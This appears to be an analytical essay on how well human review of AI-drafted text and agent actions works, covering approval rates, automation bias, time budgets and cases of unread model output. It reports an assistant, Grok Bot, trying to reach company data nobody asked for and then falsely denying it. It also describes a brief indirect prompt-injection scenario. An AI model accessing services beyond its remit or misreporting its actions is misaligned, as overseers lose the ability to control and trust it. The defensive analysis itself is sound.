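An individual can have a small version of the same arrangement by using an assistant that reads and drafts but can't send anything. People using Argon in the Gemini app have a similar choice between ordinary chat and tasks that the model carries out on its own through more than 40 outside services, including the restaurant-booking service OpenTable. If the model misunderstands the date in a chat, the user gets a useless suggestion, but the same mistake in a task may lead a restaurant to hold a table for someone who never comes.

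An assistant that can't send messages can still disclose its user's information by looking things up online. It has to send a search query or request a page, and a query about a particular illness or legal dispute reveals something about the person asking. Someone who needs help with a confidential complaint would do better to supply the documents and turn off web access. Even then, the company that provides the model receives whatever the user types, unless the model runs on the user's own device.

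Having an assistant draft messages for the user to send works well if the user reads the drafts. A tenant whose heating has failed could give the assistant her lease and ask for a letter to the landlord. If the draft has the wrong date for the breakdown, she can correct it before sending the letter herself.

But the assistant has also told her, wrongly, that her lease lets her stop paying rent until the heating works, and she stops paying. She checked the letter because she was about to send it, but she didn't check the advice. Following it costs the landlord far more than a wrong date in the letter would have, and she could lose the flat. No setting for outgoing messages would have helped, since she didn't send the advice to anyone. She could have caught the mistake by asking which clause allowed it and reading that clause herself.

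## Whether reviewers catch what they are asked to catch

Suppose an AI support agent drafts an email telling a customer that her refund will arrive on Friday, when the company's refunds take two weeks. An employee has to approve the email. To stop the mistake, he must notice the date, know or look up how long refunds take, have time to check, and be willing to reject the draft.

A reviewer who is fairly good at each step can still miss most bad drafts. If he succeeds at each of the four steps 80% of the time, and the steps are independent, he catches 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 41%, of the bad drafts. To catch 80%, the rate used earlier for a careful reviewer, he would have to succeed about 95% of the time at every step.

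### Noticing the mistake

In the 1990s, the psychologists Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick used a simulated flying task to study whether people catch a computer's mistakes. They gave some students a computer aid that was usually right. These students missed more of the events the aid failed to flag than students who watched the instruments without help. Some also followed the aid's advice when the instruments contradicted it. This tendency to accept a machine's output over one's own checking or other evidence is called automation bias.

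Approval fatigue is the tendency, after many routine requests, to approve new ones without reading them. It differs from automation bias, which can lead even a reviewer who reads a draft closely to believe it too readily.

To test how well people notice a dangerous request, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not for what. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it, while Claude Code's automatic classifier blocked 89% of the same commands.

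Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. The decline looks like approval fatigue, but fatigue can't explain most of the misses, because testers approved about five in six dangerous commands even when they had seen only a few requests.

Anthropic sells Claude Code, so it has an interest in this result. The testers worked in an artificial environment with none of their own files at risk, so they may have been less careful than a programmer protecting a real project. But people who know they are being watched usually take more care, and the commands were meant to be obvious.

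Physicians did slightly better in a 2025 simulation. Twenty primary care physicians reviewed AI-drafted replies to 18 patient messages, and four of the drafts contained errors. For each faulty draft, at least 13 of the 20 missed the error, according to PCMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*. Epocrates' *AI tools help draft patient messages but may introduce critical errors* (2025) gives the range as 13 to 15, which means that only 25% to 35% of the physicians properly addressed any given error. Medical Economics reports that all but one physician sent at least one reply containing an error.

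The physicians were experts and had the whole draft in front of them, yet three-quarters of them considered the drafts safe. They sent 35% to 45% of the faulty drafts unchanged, well below the share in which they missed the error, so some physicians must have edited a faulty draft and left the error in. The fact that a draft was edited is therefore only weak evidence that somebody checked it.

### What an approval rate can't show

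Claude Code users approve 97% of permission requests. Anthropic takes this as a sign that many users click without reading. That may well be true, but the approval rate alone doesn't prove it.

Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests and 10 of them are dangerous. One user refuses exactly those 10, for an approval rate of 99%. Another refuses 30 harmless requests because she dislikes the agent's approach, but approves the rest, including all 10 dangerous ones. Her approval rate is 97%, which makes her look more careful than the first user. Only someone who knows which requests were dangerous can tell these users apart, which is why the planted command is much better evidence than the approval rate.

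The approval rate also leaves out requests that users have chosen not to see. Anthropic reports that 62% of users have turned off permission checks at some point or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, which are typed instructions that can do almost anything on a computer. These choices may hide only harmless requests, or they may also hide dangerous ones.

Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety system had flagged, using a model to grade the harm in each. Of the sessions in which a person approved the actions, 6.3% contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of auto mode sessions. This difference fits the experiment, but users chose their own mode, and people who choose manual approval may be doing riskier work. The figures also cover only flagged sessions, so they don't measure how often either kind of session goes wrong.

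### Something to check against

Review seems to work much better on notes that a computer has transcribed from speech. *For the record*, a review of research on voice technology in healthcare, reports that human checking cut clinically significant errors in such notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. This is probably because a clinician reading a transcript often remembers what was said, while a physician reading a model's answer to a patient may have to search the patient's record to check it.

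Reviewers have particular trouble with omissions, because they have to notice something that isn't there. A wrong dose is visible in the draft, but if the draft fails to mention that a drug is unsafe for someone with kidney disease, the reviewer has to think of that risk unprompted. Reading more slowly may not help much, but a short list of what the message must contain probably would.

Some reviewers receive text that its sender couldn't check. Tate and Yang, in *‘Like drinking from a firehose’*, describe employees who use AI to write reports in fields they don't know and then pass them to an expert for a "sanity check". If overworked experts leave, their employers may replace them with junior staff who trust the output more readily. The problem is plausible, but Tate and Yang base their account on a panel discussion with people from industry and don't measure how common it is.

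A reviewer who lacks knowledge may be tempted to ask the agent, but its answer can be wrong. NewCore's *xAI's Grok Bot Reached for Corporate Data Unprompted, Then Said It Hadn't* (2026) describes a user who asked Grok Bot, xAI's assistant for companies, whether it had tried to reach company data on its own. The bot answered that it had made no such calls, but a log kept by separate software showed that it had. Nothing in the bot's chat history contradicted its answer, so a user with no other record would have had little reason to doubt it.

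### Finding the time

In June 2025, the technology chief of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double their output within a year, measured by merged pull requests, meaning those that a project accepts. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026. Among the 564 who were active for at least three months, output reached 2.09 times its earlier level.

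| Measure | Before the target | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer each month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Share merged | 91% | 85% |
| Share with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Share with a written comment from a human reviewer | About 39% | About 21% |
| Share with an automatic AI review | About 19% | About 84% |

The company's total volume of pull requests grew faster than output per developer, to 3.1 times its earlier level, while the number of reviewers grew to only 1.5 times its earlier level. Each reviewer therefore had about twice as much to review. The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month but approved roughly twice as many without comment. The total volume and the shares in the table imply that the number of pull requests with a written human comment rose by about two-thirds, while the number without one roughly quadrupled.

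The merge rate fell from 91% to 85%, which He and colleagues describe as essentially flat. Reverts, in which developers undo a change after merging it, became a slightly smaller share of all pull requests. This is decent evidence against a sudden collapse in quality, because if the company had begun merging large amounts of obviously broken code, developers would probably have had to revert it.

Neither the merge rate nor the revert rate measures how well people review. A reviewer who approves everything produces a high merge rate. The revert rate counts only faults that somebody noticed and fixed by undoing the change, and many faults take longer to appear or are fixed with a further change instead. He et al. acknowledge that their measures miss defects, service failures and code that becomes harder to maintain.

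The rates may have stayed flat for at least three reasons. The automatic reviewers may have caught what people used to catch, much of the earlier human review may have been unnecessary, or the faults may not have surfaced yet. The company's managers would want to know which explanation is right, because only the last should worry them.

There are also signs that the reviewers checked AI code before approving it. He and colleagues compared pull requests by the same author in the same month, adjusting for size, and found that those the company labelled as AI-written drew about 9% more human comments and took about 20% longer to get from the first human review to merging. An approval without a comment doesn't prove carelessness, since a reviewer may read a good change and have nothing to add.

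*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examines other software projects, across 224 organisations, and finds that people other than the author reviewed about 80% of pull requests that showed no sign of AI. The typical rate for AI pull requests was 8.1 percentage points lower, but weighting the results by contributor removes this gap. Among the heavily automated contributors the paper calls "fleet operators", the rate was around 50% in early 2024, before agents could have affected it, and later dropped below 30%. In repositories that were active throughout, it fell only to about 40%.

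*3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) is more encouraging, since the typical project in its sample merged almost nothing without review. Projects that did skip review seemed to choose by risk, leaving 69% of agents' test changes unreviewed but only 25% of agents' bug fixes. Yet *On Autopilot?* (2026) finds that most pull requests written by a person with AI closed without any explicit review. Contributors who owned little of the code got faster approval and less scrutiny than core members, though a cautious project would scrutinize them more.

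These findings may be compatible, because *3100 Opinions* counts by project, so it gives a small library the same weight as a huge one. If a few very busy projects skip review, a large share of all changes could be merged unread even if most projects are careful.

### A time budget

Email has the same problem, and the reviewing time is easy to estimate beforehand. Suppose a reviewer needs one minute to read each draft, four to check the names, dates and claims, and one to correct it. At six minutes a draft, an agent that writes 200 drafts a week creates 20 hours of reviewing. Clinicians in simulations took an average of 4.5 minutes to edit a draft note, according to *For the record*. At that speed, 200 drafts would still take 15 hours.

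| Hours available each week | Drafts that can get six minutes | Time per draft if the reviewer reads all 200 |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 200 | 6 minutes |
| 10 | 100 | 3 minutes |
| 5 | 50 | 90 seconds |
| 1 | 10 | 18 seconds |

With 90 seconds per draft, the reviewer can read the refund email and fix its tone, but probably won't look up how long refunds take. If a manager allows five hours a week, the reviewer can check 50 emails properly or skim 200. If the reviewer checks properly and the agent keeps writing 200 a week, the backlog grows by 150 drafts every week. After a month it reaches 600, and someone will suggest that the reviewer work faster.

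Tate and Yang describe the same imbalance in longer documents. A person with an AI tool can produce a plausible 50-page report in 15 to 30 minutes, and an expert then spends hours correcting it. They estimate that the reviewer's share of the total effort has risen from about 20% to more than 80%. Reviewers who can't keep up sometimes "let it go".

Some of this reviewing is avoidable. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) examines a New York health system whose software drafted a reply to every patient message, including the 80% that never received a response. Staff who opened those drafts were reviewing replies that would never be sent. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) adds that errors and unnecessary detail in the drafts can give physicians more editing to do. An agent that writes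 only after a person has decided to reply, and keeps its drafts short, leaves its reviewer more time for each one.

### Being willing to refuse

A reviewer can see what is wrong with a message and send it anyway. Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich posted AI-written comments on r/ChangeMyView to measure how persuasive they were. The Reddit forum has almost four million users, who invite one another to challenge their opinions. The researchers replied to 1,061 posts. According to their paper, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), a researcher reviewed every comment "to ensure no harmful or unethical content was published."

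Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) reports that the accounts posed as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor specialising in abuse, and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter, among others. The reviewers almost certainly noticed these claims, and they knew the claims were false because they knew a model had written them. They also had time to review the comments, since 1,061 over four months is about nine a day, or less than an hour's work at six minutes each.

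So the failure was in what the team was prepared to reject. In *Unauthorized Experiment on CMV Involving AI-generated Comments*, Willison quotes one of the invented personas and asks how it fitted the team's aim of posting nothing unethical. The team evidently had a narrower idea of harm than its critics. Its summary doesn't give the number of comments it rejected, which would help to show what the check achieved.

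The main objection was about consent, which the check didn't address. The forum's users had not agreed to take part in an experiment, nobody had asked the moderators, and the rules banned AI-generated comments. The researchers admitted breaking that rule. They argued that the subject was important enough to justify it, and that telling people about the AI would have made the study impossible.

A reviewer checking one comment at a time can't solve the problem of consent, because even a kind, accurate comment would have gone to somebody who hadn't agreed to be a research subject. The only adequate response was to stop the experiment, but the person reading the comments belonged to the team that wanted to finish it. The university's ethics committee was more independent, and it approved the study.

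The university gave the lead researcher a formal warning but at first defended publication, saying the risks were minimal, according to the moderators' account in Retraction Watch. After Reddit threatened legal action, the university told 404 Media that the results would not be published. It also promised that its ethics committee would consult online communities before future studies of this kind, according to Live Science.

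Most reviewers face more ordinary pressures to approve. At the company that He and colleagues studied, the target was based on the number of merged pull requests, so a reviewer who rejected a change also lowered a coworker's count. A user who refuses a permission request may have to find another way to finish the task.

People seem more willing to reject a model's output when rejecting it is easy. The 75 health professionals in the New York study used only 19.4% of the AI's drafts. They could ignore a draft and write their own reply, whereas a Claude Code user who ignores a permission request stops the work. The low figure shows that people don't accept whatever a model writes when the software makes it easy to decline. It doesn't show that the staff were good at finding errors, because some of the unused drafts were probably fine.

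### Comparing approval gates

The design of an approval gate affects how much it demands of the reviewer. Four common choices have different benefits and costs.

| Design | What it helps with | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse if nobody answers | A reviewer who is asleep, busy or away | Useful actions fail too |
| Present requests in batches | Constant interruptions, and errors that repeat across drafts | One click can release many mistakes |
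| Show the recipient and the full text | Wrong addresses and visibly bad claims | More to read |
| Add a second reader | Errors that the first reader misses | Up to twice the reviewing time |

The Grok Bot incident is an example of refusal by default. NewCore, a security company, routes its employees' agents through a gateway that it also sells to customers. The gateway holds a request, notifies the owner's phone, and lets the request through only if the owner approves it within three minutes. Over five days, two Grok Bots made 31 requests that nobody had asked for, to services including Gmail, Slack and Google Calendar. The gateway blocked all of them, including some made while the owner's laptop was closed.

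Cybernews' *Grok Bot kept trying to access company data* reports that the bots persisted after "being told to stop", which slightly overstates what happened. One owner had turned down four offers of recurring check-ins, and the bot had replied that it would stop offering them, but declining a service isn't quite the same as forbidding access. xAI said the requests came from a built-in background feature. It has since added a setting to turn the feature off, but the feature is still on by default.

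All 31 requests were attempts to read data, according to Playtech's *Grok, inteligența artificială a lui Elon Musk, a încercat să acceseze e-mailuri*, although the connected services could also send email and post messages. The case therefore doesn't show anyone catching a bad message, or exercising good judgement, since the gateway automatically refused requests that nobody answered. This default is useful because an absent reviewer can't check or refuse anything. If silence had counted as approval, all 31 requests would have gone through.

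NewCore has an interest in publishing a case where its product worked, and the conditions suited the product. The two bots made 31 requests in five days, or about three a day each, few enough for a notification to still seem unusual. If an agent made 200 requests a day, its owner might start approving them without reading them, and the time limit would then offer no protection. The gate would also refuse useful requests overnight along with the rest, which would be a problem for a company that needs work done then.

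Batching requests reduces the interruptions. Reviewers who see 20 invitations side by side are more likely to spot that all of them give the same wrong day, and they only have to look up the right day once. But a single "approve all" button would make the batch worse than 20 separate requests. A safer version would leave every draft unselected and let the reviewer reject one without holding up the others. The drop in Anthropic's experiment after 50 requests is a reason to keep batches small, although the experiment didn't test batches.

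Reviewers need to see the full text, but that is not enough, since the testers had the dangerous command on their screens and the physicians had the whole draft. Showing the full text works best when the problem is obvious from the message itself, as with a witness statement addressed to the police. For the refund email, it would help the reviewer more to see the company's refund policy next to the promised date. The reviewer could then compare the two in a few seconds instead of searching for several minutes, provided the software finds the right policy and copies it exactly instead of letting the agent summarise it.

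A second reader helps if the two work separately. Between 13 and 15 of the 20 physicians missed each faulty draft. If two of them, picked at random, had read a draft that 15 missed, the chance of at least one catching the error would have been

1 − (15/20 × 14/19) ≈ 45%

For a draft that 13 missed, the same calculation gives about 59%. These are large improvements on the 25% and 35% for one reader, but two readers would still miss roughly half the errors, and reviewing 200 drafts would now take 40 hours. The calculation also holds only if neither reader relaxes because a colleague is checking too.

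The other reader can be software. In Anthropic's experiment, the classifier blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, and people refused only six of those it allowed. Adding the classifier to human review therefore raises the number caught from 143 to 943, while adding people to the classifier raises it from 937 to 943. People refused about 15% of the commands that the classifier blocked but only about 5% of those it missed, so the commands that were hard for the software were mostly hard for people too. People might add more when they review emails, where the mistake is often a promise that only a colleague would know is wrong.

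Any company can measure its own reviewers the way Anthropic's vendor did, by planting known mistakes among the drafts and making sure the software never sends them. If a reviewer catches five out of 20, the true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 10% to 50%, so a manager can conclude that the reviewer isn't catching 80%.

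## What goes wrong when a person passes on model text unread

The physicians and testers who missed planted errors were at least looking at the text and deciding whether to approve it. When someone passes on the model's text unread, every error in the draft gets out. A few of the protections of using a human intermediary remain, because they depend only on a person doing the sending.

| Protection | Does it survive if the person doesn't read? | Why |
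|---|---|---|
| The agent can't send anything itself | Yes, in a narrow sense | The text waits for a person, who then sends it |
| Lower volume | Partly | People are slower than software, but pasting takes seconds, so one person can still send hundreds of messages a day |
| Delay | Partly | News can arrive before the message goes out, but the sender may not realise that it affects the message |
| Choice of recipient | Partly | The sender usually picks the address, but can't tell whether the text suits the person there |
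| Checking the content | No | Nobody compares the text with anything |
| Added knowledge | No | The sender may know the right date but never sees the wrong one |
| An answerable name | Yes, but it misleads | Readers know whom to ask, and assume that this person checked the text |

The most trouble comes from attaching the name of a person who is answerable for the text, because readers then catch fewer of its errors. Suppose, as an invented example, that 5% of messages are seriously wrong, and that readers catch half of the errors in messages labelled as AI but only a tenth of those in messages from a colleague. If an agent posts 200 labelled messages, readers believe five errors. If a person relays the same 200 messages unread, they believe nine. The agent would have to post 360 messages for readers to believe nine errors. An agent with no limit would soon pass that number, but one that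 software limits to 200 messages would do less damage than the person.

### Made-up quotations in a news article

On 13 February 2026, the technology news site Ars Technica published an article about the agent that had attacked Scott Shambaugh. The article quoted Shambaugh saying things he had never said. According to Futurism's *Drawing Lines*, he pointed this out, and two days after publication the site replaced the article with an apology. Ars Technica's *Editor's Note* (2026) attributes the error to "fabricated quotations generated by an AI tool" and says that publishing them violated the site's written policy. TheWrap's *Ars Technica Fires Reporter Over AI-Generated Quotes* reports that the policy requires clear labels on AI-generated material.

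The reporter had used an experimental tool built on Claude Code as well as ChatGPT, according to OECD's *Ars Technica Fires Reporter After AI-Generated Fabricated Quotes Published* (2026). He said publicly that he had been working while ill and had mistaken ChatGPT's paraphrase of Shambaugh for Shambaugh's own words. If so, the quotations probably sounded like Shambaugh, and a reader who knew his opinions would have had little reason to suspect them. Only a comparison with the original could have exposed them, and that would have been easy because anyone could have searched Shambaugh's public blog for each quotation.

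The article had a second author, and Ars Technica had covered the risks of relying on AI for years. Neither prevented the error, perhaps because a quotation in a colleague's draft looks like something the colleague has already checked. A labelling policy doesn't help either if nobody realises there is AI text to label. The site reviewed its recent work, found no other cases, and dismissed the reporter.

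### Invented cases in court filings

Lawyers support their arguments by citing earlier court decisions, which the judge and the opposing side then look up. Language models sometimes invent these decisions, including the names of the parties and a page number. The French lawyer Damien Charlotin keeps a public list, *AI Hallucination Cases*, of rulings on filings that contained such material. He mostly limits it to cases in which the court found, or at least implied, that a party had relied on the invented material.

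Charlotin's list of AI hallucinations in legal filings contained 129 cases from 12 countries in spring 2025, according to The Decoder's *Lawyers submitted AI-generated fake legal content* (2025). *Database of AI hallucinations in legal filings* (2026) recorded 1,545 cases by 4 June 2026. Vaquill AI (2026), a company that writes about legal technology, reports 2,184 cases on 10 October 2026, of which 1,492 were in the United States. The list grew by about 27 cases a week between the first two counts and about 35 a week between the last two.

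Some of this growth may come from judges and opposing lawyers looking harder, or from Charlotin finding older rulings. The list also leaves out every invented citation that no court noticed, so it can't show what share of filings contain one.

Publicity hasn't solved the problem. Willison (2025) writes in *AI Hallucination Cases* that he was naive to expect the story of the first widely reported case, in 2023, to "inoculate" lawyers against the same mistake.

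Specialised software doesn't remove the need to check either. Legal research tools that look up documents before answering still hallucinate 17% to 33% of the time, according to a 2025 study by Magesh and colleagues that UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites. If a lawyer asked such a tool ten questions, and each answer independently had a 17% chance of containing a hallucination, the chance of at least one would be

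1 − (1 − 0.17)^10 ≈ 84%

An invented case is one of the easiest errors to catch, since a lawyer only has to look it up and find that it isn't there, so the lawyers in Charlotin's list didn't need more expertise to avoid these mistakes. A real case that the model has misdescribed is harder to catch, because somebody has to read the decision.

Passing on unread text also harms people who had no say in how the lawyer worked. In AFP's *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026), New York judge Linda Kevins warned that such filings waste the time and money of the other side and the court. She also worried about judges "whose names are falsely invoked as authors of the bogus opinions". Charlotin told AFP that lawyers sometimes win despite the invented citations because their case was good. In those cases, the citations only damaged the lawyer's credibility.

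### Botshit

In *Beware of Botshit* (2024), the management researchers Timothy Hannigan, Ian McCarthy and André Spicer coined the word "botshit" for false chatbot text that a person uses for a task, for example by putting it in a report. Until someone uses the text, it is only a hallucination. A court case invented by a chatbot becomes botshit when a lawyer includes it in a filing.

The word comes from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's account of bullshit, in which a liar pays attention to the truth in order to hide it, while a bullshitter doesn't care whether a statement is true. A person who relays text unread is like the bullshitter in asserting things without having considered whether they are true. But many such people do care about accuracy and trust the tool, so the word is unfair to them and works better as a description of the text. The Ars Technica reporter, for example, presumably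 didn't want to publish false quotations.

Hannigan, McCarthy and Spicer sort the uses of a chatbot by how much the truth of its answers matters and how easily someone can verify them. Truth hardly matters in a list of possible names for a cat, but it matters a great deal in a citation or a forecast of next year's sales. Citations are easy to verify, so a person who looked each one up before sending the draft would catch most of the invented ones. Even a careful reader might have to tell the recipient that nobody could check the forecast.

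Passing on model text under a human name also hides its origin, which changes how people read it. A person who gives an exact page number has usually looked at the page, so readers reasonably treat precise detail as a sign of knowledge. But a model can produce the same detail without a source. A reader who believes that a lawyer wrote a court filing might start with the argument, instead of looking up the citations first as they would if they knew a model had written it. An invented decision also gains credibility from the lawyer who signs the filing and the judge it names.

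### Details and instructions that the sender didn't notice

A draft can contain something true that the sender never meant to share. Suppose an employee asks a chatbot to help her request leave for an operation, then asks in the same conversation for an email telling a client that a project will be late. The model may mention the operation to explain the delay. She would notice this at once if she read the email, and only she could, since the client doesn't know the operation was private.

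People can also pass on the whole conversation. In July 2025, Fast Company reported that nearly 4,500 shared ChatGPT conversations were appearing in Google searches, some about users' health and relationships. The users had created links to their chats and ticked an option that let search engines find them, but many probably thought they were sending a friend a useful answer and forgot how much they had told the chatbot to get it. OpenAI withdrew the option the day after the report.

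Other text does harm because readers follow it. Models that help with programming sometimes recommend software packages that don't exist. In 2024 the security researcher Bar Lanyado registered an empty package under a name that chatbots kept inventing, and people downloaded it thousands of times. He also found the name in the installation instructions of a public research project from Alibaba, the Chinese technology company. Nobody has shown that a chatbot wrote that line, but if a criminal had registered the name first, anyone who followed the instructions could have installed the criminal's code. Whoever added the line could have discovered the problem by trying it.

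Other AI systems may also read the text a person passes on. An employee might ask a chatbot to summarise a web page, and the summary might repeat an instruction that an outsider put there. If the employee pastes the summary into the company's handbook without reading it, the outsider's instruction enters a source that other people and programs trust, and an agent that answers staff questions can then find it.

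### Messages that ask readers to spread them

For *The Rise of Parasitic AI* (2025), an essay on the forum LessWrong, Adele Lopez collected public posts, many of them on Reddit, by people who believed their chatbot had awakened as a conscious personality. These users posted long declarations the chatbot had written. Some also posted "seeds", prompts meant to bring out the same personality in other people's chats. At times two users replied to each other by pasting in what their chatbots wrote, so the people did little except carry text between models.

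Lopez thinks such posts became common in the spring of 2025, mainly among users of the ChatGPT model GPT-4o. She calls the personalities parasitic because they spread through their users and sometimes seemed to harm them. A text can spread this way without having intentions, as chain letters do. People copy them for the promised luck, and the letters that persuade the most people to copy them become the most common.

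Her evidence is interesting but weak. She searched for posts of this kind, so they don't show how many users had the experience. Users usually posted only part of a conversation, which makes it hard to tell whether the chatbot suggested spreading the message or the user asked for something to spread. Models also tend to go along with an enthusiastic user, and users who read the same forums may have copied each other's ideas and vocabulary. To test the seeds, someone would have to enter them in some new chats and ordinary role-playing prompts in others, then compare the results.

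Still, people clearly posted a lot of model text, and some of it included requests to pass it on. Many of these people had probably read every word and admired it. Requiring them to read the text before posting it would have made little difference, because they were not detached enough from the model.

### The recipient does the checking

Curl, a free program for transferring data, runs on billions of devices. Its developers used to pay people who reported security flaws. In *Death by a thousand slops* (2025), project leader Daniel Stenberg estimated that about 20% of that year's reports were "AI slop" and only about 5% described a genuine vulnerability.

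Stenberg had a security team of seven. Three or four of them reviewed each report, spending between half an hour and three hours each. A worthless report therefore took the team between 1.5 and 12 hours of combined work, though its sender might have spent only a few minutes on it. With one genuine report in 20, the team spent at least 30 hours reviewing reports for each real flaw it found.

Recipients can usually ignore bad mail safely, but a security team that ignores a report may leave a vulnerability in widely used software. Curl's developers therefore had to check each report, and a confident, well-organised one about a flaw that didn't exist took longer to dismiss than a badly written one. The project stopped paying rewards at the end of January 2026, partly to remove the incentive to send unchecked reports.

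People could use AI and still send useful reports. In the autumn of 2025 a security researcher, Joshua Rogers, sent curl a long list of possible faults he had found with AI tools, and the developers made about 50 fixes as a result. By the spring of 2026, Stenberg was seeing much less slop and far more reports, many of them good. The reports had become more useful because the models had improved, but the volunteers had no more time to read them.

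### After the correction

An invented case can continue to mislead people after a judge rejects it. If the judge names the case in the ruling, the name enters the official record, and a researcher who searches for it may find it there. UNC Law Library discusses how legal databases have chosen to represent these hallucinated authorities. A careful lawyer will see why the name appears, but someone in a hurry, or an AI tool that searches the same records, may register only that the search returned a result.

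A sender who hasn't read the text will also have trouble correcting it. Suppose an employee sends 50 model-written letters to customers without reading them, then learns that refunds take two weeks. She doesn't know which letters promised a refund by Friday, so she has to read all 50. By then, some customers may have spent the money they were expecting.

Errors also spread into later work that depends on them, which happened within a day when OpenAI released hundreds of mathematical manuscripts.

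### 722 manuscripts with a warning

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts on 372 mathematical problems, produced by a model it had not released. It withdrew three the next day, as Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports. One contained a sign error, and the other two used a construction that depended on it. OpenAI revised 14 others to repair proofs, correct claims and update a citation, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026).

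The release was unusual because OpenAI told readers that the results were at different stages of verification and that some of the unverified ones might contain errors. It also provided versions of many of the proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of an argument. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that about 42% of the main results had a Lean version and that OpenAI described the manuscripts as "raw research data".

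Formal checking in Lean is an excellent way to catch a wrong sign. If Lean accepts a proof, the conclusion follows from the assumptions as written in Lean. But a person still has to check that the Lean statement means the same as the claim in the paper. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems* points out that formal checking also doesn't settle whether the assumptions are sensible or the result is important.

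OpenAI's earlier, smaller release, *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, presented ten results in August with Lean proofs that left no step unverified, according to Quartz (2026). Alex Townsend, a mathematician at Cornell, thinks the company should have announced the verified manuscripts first this time too. Publishing the rest sooner lets outsiders start work on them, but it also leaves the checking to those outsiders.

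One mathematician would need about three years to read all the manuscripts at one working day each, which is very little time for a research paper. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at 30 manuscripts in his own field and found seven of them relevant. Only one of the seven had a Lean proof. Álvaro Lozano-Robledo of the University of Connecticut found even the summaries overwhelming, as they ran to about 40 pages.

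Opinions of the writing varied. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of the manuscripts AI slop and said he would probably have deleted them if a stranger had emailed them to him. Hector Pasten, a mathematician in Chile, thought the ones he saw were better at citing other authors. According to 24 Kanal's *OpenAI опубликовала 722 математические работы, но ученые уже обнаружили в них ошибки* (2026), the mathematician Melissa Lee describes a colleague who couldn't follow the manuscript on a problem he had long found interesting. Lee also asked ChatGPT about one of the results, which it called a serious hallucination. This is poor evidence against the proof, because a chatbot can reject correct mathematics as well as accept errors.

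Bauerschmidt's remark about the stranger shows that a known name makes people more willing to read a manuscript. Mathematicians spent time on these manuscripts because they came from OpenAI, whose model had already produced some striking results. The company was lending its credibility to text it hadn't fully checked, much as a lawyer does by filing a document unread. The important difference is that OpenAI told readers it hadn't fully checked the text.

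OpenAI withdrew or revised 17 manuscripts in the first days, or 2.4% of the total. That figure counts only the faults found quickly, so it isn't an error rate. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be correct or fixable but some proofs to have errors, possibly serious ones. It isn't clear who found the first faults. Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* says OpenAI found them in an internal audit, while Infobae, citing Scientific American, credits outside experts with finding the one behind the three withdrawals.

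Readers could judge the unchecked proofs better if they knew what the model does when it can't solve a problem. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that the model worked on roughly 4,000 problems, and International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that OpenAI published the results it considered significant enough. Sutherland wants OpenAI to publish the problems the model couldn't solve as well. An unchecked proof deserves some trust if the model usually reports that it couldn't solve a problem, but much less if it often writes a confident but false proof instead.

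OpenAI handles corrections well. It records each one as a new version and keeps the earlier versions public, and each withdrawn manuscript has a note explaining the gap in its argument. A mathematician who has relied on an older version can therefore find out what was wrong with it. Very few people who relay a chatbot's text by email offer anything similar.

### Articles under invented names

Two days after the mathematics release, OpenAI published *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, which covers two influence campaigns that used ChatGPT, one from Iran and one from Russia. The Iranian campaign placed almost 100 articles in about a dozen outlets between July 2025 and October 2026, under the names of seven invented writers.

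The operators gave ChatGPT an English draft and a publication's submission requirements and asked it to suggest edits, according to Digital Trends' *ChatGPT is already being weaponized to publish war propaganda in US newsrooms*. After approving the changes, they asked it for an email to the editor. They later had it write social media comments that appeared to come from readers, according to Hindustan Times' *Iranian operatives used AI to plant fake stories in US media*.

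These people did review the text, but they wanted it to mislead, and reading it carefully helped them do that. Requiring a person's approval can't protect readers from an operator who wants to mislead them.

Nobody has publicly established who was behind the campaign. VOA's *Open AI says Iranian regime used ChatGPT to create fake articles* blames agents of the Iranian regime, but OpenAI said it could not tell whether the operators were connected to the government. It thought their activity looked like a service for hire.

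The Russian campaign depended much less on AI writing. It ran a research organisation in Latin America called the Social Research Center, whose local employees apparently didn't know they were working for Russians. According to Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, the employees did much of the published research themselves. A "written by AI" label would have been false for most of it. Readers needed to know who was paying for the work, but neither they nor the employees could see that.

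The people named as authors may not know either. OpenAI had earlier acted against a Russian cluster of users who promoted the Burke Institute, a supposed think tank with dozens of misattributed articles. Fortune (2026) contacted a woman listed as an author on the institute's website, who had not known it was using her name. Other listed experts had died before the institute was founded. The institute rejects the claim that it isn't a legitimate think tank. The Council on Foreign Relations reports that the people behind the campaign also tried to place papers by fictitious authors on real academic websites.

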